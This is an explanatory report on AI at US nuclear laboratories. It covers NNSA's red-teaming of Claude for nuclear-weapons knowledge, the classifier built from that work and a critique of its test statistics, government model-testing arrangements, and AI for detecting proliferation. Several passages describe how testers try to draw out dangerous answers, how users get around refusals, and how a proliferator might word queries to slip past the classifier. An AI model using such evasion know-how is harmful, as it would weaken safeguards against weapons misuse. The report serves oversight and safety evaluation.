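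The planned uses are mostly scientific. They include studying how plutonium ages, analyzing experimental data, designing better experiments, and running facilities more efficiently. Los Alamos National Laboratory also lists "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats" but does not explain the phrase. If it means limiting what AI models will tell people about biological weapons, it is AI safety work.

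Anyone who uses Venado needs a security clearance and a reason to see the information involved. Because OpenAI's o3 runs on a government computer within a closed network, questions and answers do not pass through OpenAI's commercial service. The August 2025 announcement does not specify whether OpenAI employees with clearances may see them. Models on a closed network can easily become outdated because someone has to bring in each new one and have it approved, and by late 2026 o3 was several generations old.

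Amazon provides a second way to do classified computing. In June 2026, NNSA opened a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, that can handle information up to Secret/Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). Restricted Data is a legal category, with its own clearance rules, that covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. The service links the laboratories with the plants that make warhead parts, and it will run NNSA's first Genesis projects. The announcement does not name any AI models. A shared cloud could eventually make it easier to give every site the same model, but one compromised account could also expose more weapons information.

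In December 2025, Google began giving scientists at all 17 laboratories access to AI co-scientist, a system based on its Gemini models that proposes and criticizes hypotheses. Nvidia mainly supplies hardware and sends some of it early. Los Alamos was due to receive a Vera Rubin server for testing in the summer of 2026. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is on the department's list of Genesis partners, but that alone is weak evidence that laboratory scientists use Grok.

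The stated value of these contributions is growing. In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced more than $800 million in commitments from Genesis partners. By late November it valued the AI tools and computing it had secured from them at $2.5 billion. This support is in kind, and Congress did not appropriate it. Its value depends on how one prices access to software that costs a company little to share. Free access can also become expensive once scientists have built their work around one supplier's model.

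The department has started to look at alternatives. In August 2026 it invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative. A laboratory with its own copy of an open model can keep running it even if the developer changes its terms or has a dispute with the government.

### What happened to Claude?

Before 2026, Anthropic had two kinds of arrangement with the laboratories. The first was ordinary use by staff. Livermore offered Claude to all of its roughly 10,000 staff, for work that Anthropic said would include nuclear deterrence, energy and materials science. Lawrence Berkeley also had Claude, and Idaho National Laboratory was trying it for coding and other tasks, according to FedScoop.

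Anthropic's other arrangement was with NNSA. By August 2025 the two had spent more than a year working out how to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). They had also built a classifier, a program that flags potentially harmful conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic hoped to do more under the Genesis Mission, but its announcement said cautiously that it "aspires to expand existing arrangements" and described "potential future arrangements."

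On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the government, ended its agreement with Anthropic the same day, as Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

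Reports differed on how quickly the laboratories had to act. According to PBS, most agencies had to stop at once and only the Pentagon had six months. FedScoop and *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported a six-month period for agencies already using the technology. Even with six months, Livermore would have had to stop around the end of August.

The Pentagon's separate "supply chain risk" designation applies to military contractors, so it does not directly govern a laboratory's work for the Energy Department. But Sandia and, to a lesser extent, Livermore also work for the Defense Department, and those projects could fall under it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth originally announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which might also have affected the firms that run the laboratories.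 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the formal notice was much narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). The designation survived a court challenge in September, as Croxton reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

Trump's order was the bigger threat to the laboratories. In March an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology." That would cover both Livermore's staff accounts and the joint work with NNSA. The outcome of the review is unclear. Anthropic was not on the department's later list of Genesis partners, which suggests that the relationship suffered but does not show that Livermore's scientists lost access to Claude or that NNSA stopped testing it.

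The classifier is less exposed to the order, because Anthropic runs it on its own service and can keep doing so without a government contract. New tests are more exposed because they require government specialists and company engineers to work together. If the order ended that cooperation, NNSA lost close access to one of the world's most capable models because of a dispute over military contracts.

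## How do the laboratories test AI models for nuclear risk?

NNSA's nuclear specialists began testing Claude in April 2024. They tried to draw out answers that could help someone build a weapon, and later helped Anthropic build a filter for such conversations. NNSA has released very little about the work. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, which described the method in August 2025, hoping other companies would copy it.

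### Why a company cannot do this alone

A chatbot's answer about weapons design is dangerous mainly if it is correct. Language models can produce convincing but false technical detail, and someone who relied on a wrong answer might waste months. Checking an answer often requires classified information, which an AI company's uncleared staff cannot see. A university physicist can only compare the answer with published work.

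Even if a cleared expert only marks an answer as correct, the mark confirms a secret to anyone who sees it. Questions can reveal secrets too, because a specialist's follow-up shows which details matter. NNSA therefore needed a copy of the model in a place where only people with clearances could see the questions, answers and scores.

A company can still learn something from unclassified tests. OpenAI (2024) ran several on its reasoning model o1 and reported them in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. A senior member of its national security team recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists with industry and government experience. They studied the company's risk thresholds, completed a 20-question screening, and then questioned a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Using this version was sensible because testers can't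 find out what information a model could provide if it refuses to answer, and users sometimes find ways around refusals.

Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the questions for two further tests. OpenAI reported that the finished version of o1 scored 70 percent on one of them, which suggests that the model knew a good deal of nuclear engineering. OpenAI used no classified information, so the score does not show whether o1 could help with the secret parts of weapons work. The company acknowledged that a full nuclear evaluation would require the Energy Department.

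NNSA needs the companies just as much. It cannot obtain a closed model without the developer's consent, and only the developer can change how that model behaves or monitor what customers ask it.

### A year of red-teaming

NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed the test was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot ran through February 2025, which gave NNSA time to also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

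Wendin Smith, who then led NNSA's counterterrorism office, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation." Anthropic withheld the findings from the public because they were sensitive, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. The public has never learned whether Claude gave any dangerous answers.

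Even a reassuring result would be hard to interpret. A model that reveals nothing may lack the knowledge or have been trained to withhold it, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions. Testing a version without safety training would help distinguish the first two possibilities, but Anthropic did not specify in its account whether NNSA had one.

The results also become outdated quickly. NNSA spent about ten months testing two models, while leading developers now release new ones every few months. In August 2025 Anthropic said it was still working with NNSA on evaluations. The president's order to stop using the company's technology came six months later.

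### Turning secret findings into a filter

After the year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. This let the experts share some of their judgment without revealing the secret reasoning behind it, but the list presumably omits any warning sign that would itself reveal a secret.

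Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then used the list to build the classifier. It labels conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter labels email. It is separate from the training that teaches Claude to refuse some requests.

NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, because NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples that NNSA supplied. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two repeated the process. The company described the restrictions on sharing information as the hardest part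 of the project.

NNSA's involvement makes the results more credible than those of a purely internal test, but Anthropic still generated the prompts and reported the scores. The scores may also overstate how well the classifier does on new prompts, which happens when developers keep adjusting a classifier until it does well on the prompts used to test it. Developers usually prevent this by setting some prompts aside for a final test. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement whether it did so, and Axios reported that the company used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing.

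### What the test results can show

Anthropic reported that the classifier labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios first reported that the classifier had mislabeled 5.2 percent of harmless conversations as harmful, and later corrected its story to say that 5.2 percent of harmful conversations had been mislabeled as harmless.

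Anthropic did not state how many prompts of each kind it used, but its percentages imply that about 73 percent were harmful. The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts that it missed. These made up 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so the harmful share is 3.8 divided by 5.2. A set of 300 prompts would have contained roughly 219 harmful ones, of which the classifier would have missed 11, and 81 harmless ones.

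The overall accuracy figure is therefore not very informative by itself. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 73 percent on this test. On real traffic, where nearly all conversations are harmless, a program that flagged nothing would be useless but would score almost 100 percent.

The detection rate is more informative, but given the sample size, the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 97 percent. Repeated attempts would increase a person's chance of getting caught, but perhaps not by much, because someone who found wording that the classifier missed once could keep using it.

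The uncertainty about false alarms matters more. A classifier that wrongly flags a fraction *p* of harmless conversations has a (1 − *p*)^80 chance of making no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3.7 percent, so at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, a perfect score on these prompts rules out only false-alarm rates above about 3.7 percent.

Suppose that one conversation in a million is concerning. The classifier would probably catch it. But at a false-positive rate of 3.7 percent, it would also flag about 37,000 of the 999,999 harmless conversations, so a reviewer who opened a flagged conversation at random would have about a 1 in 37,000 chance of finding the real threat. The table shows how the number of false positives changes at lower rates. Its last column gives the number of harmless prompts that the classifier would have to label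 without a mistake to rule out a higher rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Harmless prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 300,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 3 million |

The 3.7 percent figure is the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the test results, and the real rate may be far lower. Applying it to every conversation probably also overstates the number of false alarms, because the harmless test prompts seem to have been about nuclear subjects, and a classifier is much less likely to mistake a recipe for a weapons query. If only one conversation in a thousand touched on anything nuclear, and the classifier ignored all the others, the 37,000 false alarms would fall to 37, which a small team could read in an afternoon. But a test made up of nuclear prompts cannot establish whether the classifier would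 ignore the other conversations.

However, the calculation assumes that real conversations resemble the test prompts, and Anthropic found the real ones "more complex and surprising." When it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic (it has not published how large), the classifier flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news, so the false-positive rate in practice was not zero. Anthropic handled these cases with a second step, which it calls hierarchical summarization, that reviews several flagged conversations together. The additional context showed that people were just discussing the news.

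A second step of this kind can compensate for a first step that raises many false alarms. Dismissing 99 percent of them would reduce 37,000 false alarms to 370. But the second step can also dismiss a real threat, and Anthropic has not published an error rate for the two steps combined.

The best evidence from deployment came by accident. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This is stronger evidence than a test on prompts that the classifier's developers wrote. Still, Anthropic did not report how many prompts the red-teamers sent or how many, if any, the classifier missed, and a real proliferator would have more reason than a routine tester to make the conversation look like coursework.

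### Is a chatbot's help worth worrying about?

Skeptics can fairly object that most would-be bomb-makers lack nuclear material rather than information. A weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either requires an industrial-scale effort. The same view shapes NNSA's budget, where much of the nonproliferation account pays for removing, guarding and tracking material. It is also reflected in how nuclear specialists use the word "safeguards". Anthropic uses the word for its filters and other protections against misuse, but in the nuclear field, according to AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), it refers to the early detection of misused nuclear material or technology, which even someone with perfect instructions would have to evade.

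But expertise is also a barrier, and it is the one that AI might lower. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, argues that language models may soon substitute for some of the skilled people a country needs to design a bomb and hide the program. Inspectors, satellites and intercepted communications have historically made such programs hard to hide. In the article's simulation, AI quickly improves the technologies that help proliferators, while detection improves in occasional steps. Outsiders become less and less certain about who is building what, although spending on detection can still change the outcome. The results depend on assumptions about how fast each side improves, and the simulation does not measure what any existing AI model can do.

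If this argument is right, the user most worth catching is probably an engineer in a government program that already has nuclear material or could make it, since a lone amateur would get stuck much earlier. But that engineer can run a downloaded model on a private computer, where no company's classifier will screen the conversation.

The case for concern also lacks public evidence. Only people with access to NNSA's findings know whether Claude gave useful help, and both NNSA and Anthropic have reasons to take the threat seriously in public. Doing so gives NNSA a new mission and Anthropic a reputation for responsibility at a time when, as Axios noted, AI companies were racing for government contracts. The danger may still be real, but these incentives are a good reason to want evidence beyond the two organizations' own statements.

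Anthropic argues that developers should watch for dangerous nuclear knowledge as models improve, and that it is better to have a monitoring tool as well as a risk assessment. It does not claim that Claude could help someone build a bomb. It also argues that a good classifier protects legitimate users, because a company without one might make its model refuse ordinary nuclear engineering coursework. This argument holds even if the nuclear risk is small. The precautionary argument is reasonable, but it would justify the same work whatever NNSA had found, so it does not help decide how much of NNSA's scarce expertise to devote to the problem.

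Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told *Nature* in September 2026 that she is much more concerned about AI's unreliability in life-or-death settings than about its wiping out humanity. She was speaking about AI in general, but the same concern applies to a safety filter like the classifier. Its misses would matter more if officials came to rely on it.

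Another worry is that a company working closely with the weapons laboratories might gain access to some of their simulation data, which would be valuable for training AI. The laboratories can simulate nuclear reactions, aging materials and weapons effects at scales nobody else can match, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI already has researchers with security clearances who advise the laboratories on AI safety and help review proposed uses of its models in nuclear security, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

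The classifier project seems fairly unlikely to expose classified information. According to Anthropic, NNSA kept that information to itself and supplied only the indicators and some example prompts. That material is still sensitive, because a proliferator who obtained the list of indicators would know what to avoid typing. Each company that receives the list is another place it could leak from.

Anthropic nevertheless wants other companies to use the list. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool.

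### The Commerce Department's center and the TRAINS taskforce

Testing AI models for nuclear risk is one part of a wider government effort that the Commerce Department coordinates. In August 2024, the department's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models for national security risks before release. On November 20, 2024, the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) so that specialists elsewhere in government could join the testing.

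NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's original members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. (The institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.) PNNL (2024) announced that Pacific Northwest was one of the ten laboratories. The members develop test methods together and run joint red-team exercises on subjects that include nuclear and radiological security, biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and conventional military uses.

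The Trump administration kept this arrangement but renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By May 2026, the TRAINS taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. A month later, Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum behind the taskforce. CAISI's agreements with companies are based instead on instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

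On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, which helps testers tell whether a model doesn't know an answer or is refusing to give it. Specialists from other agencies may take part in the tests and give feedback through TRAINS.

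By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not break the total down by subject, so it does not show how many were nuclear tests. The agreements give the laboratories a route to models from companies that have no partnership of their own with NNSA. They are voluntary, however, and a developer could withdraw.

The voluntary reviews under Trump's executive order of June 2026 do not cover nuclear capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets a classified standard for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes, and proposes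 that independent research centers with security-cleared staff act as assessors.

NNSA's testing of AI models for nuclear risk has a similar weakness, because the same agency chooses the questions, grades the answers and decides what the public may know. Some of this is unavoidable when the answers are secret, but the federation's remedy could work here too. For instance, Los Alamos and Livermore both employ weapons designers, so one laboratory could regrade a sample of the other's tests.

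It may be getting harder for other countries to check US models. Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that the White House wants the US government to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tests them. Britain could in principle offer a well-informed second opinion on nuclear risk, because it is one of the few other countries with its own nuclear weapons designers.

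### What other developers report

Other companies publish more about biological and chemical dangers than about nuclear ones. Amazon's safety framework sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if its expert-level, interactive instruction would let a non-expert reliably make and use such a weapon, and if that help goes well beyond what public sources provide. But the automated tests in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) consist of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 408 on chemistry, and a set of problems about troubleshooting virology experiments. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes similar tests of an earlier model, including one in which the model must find mistakes in biology laboratory protocols.

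Amazon supplements the automated tests with independent studies of how much a model helps people, which can assess things that a quiz cannot. The lack of a nuclear quiz is understandable, because researchers can write a demanding biology test from published science, but the most revealing nuclear questions would have classified answers.

The threshold also fits nuclear weapons poorly because it concerns what a non-expert could do from start to finish, and hardly any non-expert could make a nuclear weapon, however good the instructions. A model might never reach the threshold and still save a team of trained engineers a year on one difficult step.

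Nuclear risk is not prominent in recent system cards from the two companies that have tested for it most openly. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives risk levels for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview summarizes its main risk findings under two headings, one for autonomy and one for chemical and biological risks. These categories don't show whether NNSA tested either model. Because nuclear results are secret, a company could publish much the same card whether its model had passed a nuclear evaluation or never had one.

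### Nuclear Threat Science and its budget

Nuclear Threat Science leads NNSA's work on AI and weapons threats. Its older and larger job is to study improvised and stolen nuclear devices. The people who do this are well suited to judging a chatbot's answers because they already study what someone outside the US weapons program could build. They draw on the weapons laboratories and production plants, and they exchange classified technical information with Britain and France under defense agreements.

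For FY2027 the Department of Energy plans to extend what it calls a "comprehensive and scalable framework" for assessing how AI and digital security threats could improve an adversary's nuclear capabilities. The framework covers both proprietary and open models, an advantage over a classifier that runs on one company's service. The department has not published its criteria. "Scalable" presumably means that specialists could repeat the assessment for each new model without another year of red-teaming.

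The framework also seems to cover more than chatbots. The department wants to study how AI tools combined with openly available computer codes could help an adversary. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations could miss this kind of help, because an AI agent could do useful work on a physics program without anyone mentioning a weapon. The department also wants to study whether AI can undermine current standards for protecting information, which probably includes whether a model could piece together a secret from scattered public facts.

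Congress enacted $148.0 million for Nuclear Threat Science in each of FY2025 and FY2026, so any growth in its AI work had to fit within a flat budget. For FY2027 the president requested $200.1 million, an increase of $52.1 million, or 35 percent. The budget table does not show AI separately, so neither the total nor the increase measures spending on AI evaluation.

Judging by the Department of Energy's explanation, AI accounts for only part of the increase. The money would also pay for experiments on nuclear materials, better computer models of threat devices, assessments for the military and intelligence agencies, and faster security reviews of new civilian reactors. Five national laboratories would share in the work. Neighboring programs that have less to do with AI would grow at similar rates, 32 percent for nuclear forensics and 34 percent for incident preparedness, which suggests a general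 expansion of counterterrorism. The department projects that Nuclear Threat Science will grow by only about 2 percent a year in later years, to $216.6 million in FY2031.

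## What does AI do for nonproliferation work?

NNSA also pays scientists to use AI to look for other countries' weapons programs. The main argument for this is that satellites, seismometers and cameras in nuclear plants produce more data than analysts can study. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) expect the growing volume of surveillance data to continue to strain the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Software that set aside the routine material would let the same few specialists get through more data, and it would be useful even if it were imperfect.

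Published research supports using AI in nonproliferation work for narrow tasks such as outlining buildings or sorting seismic signals. It gives much less reason to think that AI could find a secret weapons program by itself, because there are so few real programs to learn from.

### Searching images and documents

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* divides the study of a suspected site into four steps: establishing context, collecting images, analyzing them and drawing conclusions. AI helps most with the analysis, by picking out structures or comparing images taken on different dates.

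In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained a model to outline structures, using images of well-known nuclear complexes and a public dataset. In images of nuclear facilities from various sources, the model found most of the structures they wanted, along with some false positives. They expect this to save analysts a lot of time, which seems plausible, though an outline does not show what happens inside a building.

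In September 2020, Iran announced that it would rebuild a centrifuge assembly center underground at Natanz. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) used public satellite images to follow the construction above it. For each date, a statistical model estimated the probability that each pixel showed construction, and an algorithm then searched for dates when the pattern changed. Each image had 23,632 pixels, so testing every pixel separately with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 236 of them even if nothing had happened. Real construction usually changes neighboring pixels together, so the algorithm analyzes blocks of pixels instead.

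The researchers also knew where to look, because Natanz is one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. Even there, better image analysis would not have shown why Iran has been building a large underground facility a mile to the south, at Pickaxe Mountain. CSIS's *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran* offers at least three explanations for the work but cannot establish which is right. Iran's president agreed that satellite images could not show what was going on and called for IAEA inspectors, whom his government had barred.

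Documents might reveal a program earlier, since a country has to acquire expertise and equipment before it builds anything. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) considered this kind of early detection one of the most promising uses of AI. An analyst who finds a suspicious report also needs to know where the activity is taking place, which is difficult because places share names, descriptions are vague, and some reports are false. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory tested whether language models could work out the location from public text. Their paper, *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, concludes that the models could speed up the work, but that people must check their answers systematically against reliable geographic data.

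*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* notes that combining AI with thermal images has shown early promise, but that automatic detection remains difficult because proliferators disguise the signs of their activities.

### Telling a small explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which sends out strong compression waves (P-waves). In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other and produce stronger shear waves (S-waves), which shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists have long compared the strength of the two wave types to tell explosions from earthquakes. The method is easy to understand, but it often works poorly on small events and noisy recordings.

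Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava (2026), in *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture*, built some of this physics into a neural network that distinguishes earthquakes, quarry blasts and background noise. The network takes as input the recording, the mix of frequencies in it, and a ratio of vertical to horizontal energy, roughly *Z*² / (*N*² + *E*²), where *Z*, *N* and *E* are the vertical, north-south and east-west motions. A high ratio suggests P-waves from a nearby blast.

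They trained the network on 3,000 recordings of each kind from the US Pacific Northwest and tested it on 300 more of each. It classified 97.56 percent correctly, more than the older P-wave and S-wave method or two other neural networks. The precision and recall figures that Srivastava and colleagues give for each class imply these results:

| Actual event | Labeled earthquake | Labeled blast | Labeled noise |
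|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 290 | 8 | 2 |
| Quarry blast | 9 | 288 | 3 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The network therefore missed 4 percent of the blasts and mistook 2.7 percent of the earthquakes for blasts. These are good results, but a monitoring agency records far more earthquakes than explosions, and at the same error rate the network would mistake about 270 of every 10,000 earthquakes for blasts. The test also left out the noisiest recordings. Progress on this problem has been slower than the recent excitement about AI might suggest. A simple neural network scored above 93 percent in 1990, though on different data.

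Scientists at Livermore, funded by NNSA's nonproliferation research program, used recordings of real nuclear tests instead of quarry blasts, which are only a substitute. In *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, Barama and Kong (2025) trained a model to distinguish nuclear explosions from earthquakes, using 25,170 recordings of each. Some of the explosion recordings were extra examples created by shifting the start of the signal. The stations were roughly 550 to 2,200 kilometers from the source. The model was around 90 percent accurate, and adding more seismological measurements improved it only slightly.

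That 90 percent score may be more meaningful than a higher one from an easier test. Countries have often tested nuclear weapons repeatedly at the same site, so a model can learn to recognize the local rock instead of the explosion. Barama and Kong therefore separated training and test data by location and explosion.

Comparing results from several stations can also help catch errors. The abstract of *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning* (2025) describes a model that classifies each station's recording separately. If the model were wrong 10 percent of the time at each station and the errors were independent, it would be wrong at three stations at once only once in a thousand events. But an unusual explosion could cause it to misclassify all three recordings, so the errors may not be independent.

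Better statistical methods can help as much as neural networks. A method described in the Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* raised accuracy on a set of known US tests from 82 to 99 percent. This does not show that the method is better than Livermore's model, because the data were different.

A classifier can't identify an explosion that the monitoring system never detects. Los Alamos scientists studied whether an earthquake could hide one, using signals from earlier explosion experiments and two months of data from an international monitoring array. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) reports that their detector found a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97 percent of the time under ordinary conditions, but only 37 percent when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250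 kilometers. This matters only for very small tests; the Hiroshima bomb was nearly 9,000 times as powerful as the explosion studied. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that an earthquake can hide a test only if no more than one array can detect the explosion and no radioactive material leaks out. A tester would also need well-timed earthquakes.

### Where did the material come from?

When police seize uranium, specialists can examine its isotopes, its chemistry and the texture of its grains, and compare them with material of known origin. AI can speed up both the measurements and the comparison.

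*Interpretable machine learning models classify minerals via spectroscopy* describes a way to identify uranium minerals from how they scatter laser light. The usual method compares the whole pattern with a library of known samples, which works poorly if the library is incomplete or the measurements come from different instruments. Researchers instead trained programs on data from many instruments and institutions to recognize features that a chemist can interpret. The programs correctly matched these features to the known chemistry of uranium minerals and took only seconds on an ordinary laptop, so investigators might eventually use them in the field. Knowing the mineral narrows down where a sample came from but does not identify a specific mine.

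*High-Accuracy and Efficient Classification of Uranium Slag by Origin and Category* describes a program that sorts waste from uranium processing by origin. Such programs normally choose from a list of origins in their training data, so they may assign a sample from anywhere else to the closest match. A high score on samples from known places is therefore not the probability that an accusation against a particular country is correct.

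Debris from an explosion is hard to analyze because it contains much of the periodic table. Chemists often dissolve it in acid and separate the elements one after another. Scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI and simulations to estimate how strongly different molecules bind together, which helps chemists decide which separations to try first. The calculations needed 230 Nvidia H100 processors. The chemist who led the study called it "a baby step," and the laboratory's *Scientists Investigate Use of AI to Speed Analysis of Nuclear Materials* (2025) gives no error rate or estimate of the time saved in a real investigation.

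The same laboratory is working to make the results easier to check. *Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (Emmons, Truax and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input influenced an answer, to a program that identifies radioactive isotopes from their gamma rays. An analyst can then see whether the program relied on the gamma rays that the isotope emits. Pacific Northwest paid for both projects at least partly with internal research money, while NNSA's funding request for forensics research fell.

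Such checks matter because a mistake could lead to retaliation against the wrong country. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, sees AI in nuclear work as another way of using computers and is not especially alarmed by it. But in Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, he warned that many people wrongly think AI is "an oracle that can tell you truth." He was most concerned about using it to judge actual or possible attacks. Officials would then be under pressure to act quickly and could find a confident answer from a computer hard to reject.

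### Too few real cases

In their 2021 workshop report, Borders and colleagues judged commercial AI generally inadequate for detecting proliferation, because the signals are faint, there are few examples to train on, and one wrong conclusion can do great harm. They warned that models relying on data alone, without expert knowledge, would lead to "spectacular failures in the wild." AI has improved greatly since then, but real cases are still scarce.

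Scientists use artificial data where real data is scarce. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* explains that Sandia supplemented real photographs of uranium hexafluoride containers with computer-generated ones because public images of such objects are rare. Sandia and Pacific Northwest also built a virtual plant for reprocessing spent fuel and trained a model to detect when someone diverted material from it. The results were encouraging, but one of the researchers told Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2022) that inspectors were unlikely to use the approach soon.

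A model trained this way may learn quirks of the simulation or test site, while real samples and places vary in ways that are hard to anticipate. Humidity can change the surface of uranium oxide, for example, and a program trained on fresh samples might mistake the effects of storage for a different manufacturing process. *Model editing for distribution shifts in uranium oxide morphological analysis* (2024) describes an attempt to make models handle such differences better. Los Alamos scientists had a related problem using existing environmental sensors to look for gases and heat from reactors. Local conditions strongly affected what they could detect, and the methods could not show on their own whether a reactor was running, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Analyzing nuclear materials like a detective to enhance power plant security* (2026).

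Newer general-purpose models may need fewer nuclear examples because they have already learned from huge numbers of ordinary images and documents. Puyleart and colleagues are applying such models to surveillance pictures. These models still need testing, and as with the false-alarm test of Anthropic's classifier, a perfect score on a few cases is weak evidence. A model that found five secret programs out of five could still have a true detection rate as low as 55 percent.

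Sandia National Laboratories found that people using high-performing models sometimes miss subtle but important errors, which limits the usual safeguard of having a person check the answers. It also found that expertise affects how people respond to a model's mistakes. AI can thus save experts time on routine work while making their judgment more important in difficult cases.

### NNSA's plans and the Genesis challenges

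For FY2027, the Department of Energy plans a common system for managing the data from NNSA's nonproliferation research, with rules for its use, so that the laboratories can train models on it to find and characterize foreign weapons work. This could be more useful than another large model. If scientists at Oak Ridge can test a Livermore model on data from a site that was not in its training data, they will learn more about how it might perform abroad. But much of the data presumably comes from American facilities and experiments, so the test would still be imperfect.

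The same plan includes field experiments with small explosions to improve detection of tests that a country tries to hide. AI models are meant to help identify and interpret suspicious events quickly. The experiments could also supply new recordings of explosions of known size and location, which the models badly need.

Three Genesis challenges are more ambitious. For proliferation, the Department of Energy wants AI agents to send analysts packages of evidence, each with a confidence score. A score of 90 percent is reliable only if about nine in ten warnings with that score turn out to be right. That will be difficult to establish because there are so few confirmed cases.

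For emergencies, the department wants a system that keeps learning as new data arrive and cuts the time from detection to response from days to hours. Continual learning would help if conditions changed during an accident, but the model may no longer behave as it did when experts approved it. The forensics challenge calls for portable tools to examine samples on the spot and for shared libraries of material whose origin is known. The libraries may be more valuable than the tools, since they would help human investigators as well as AI.

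### Work that AI cannot do

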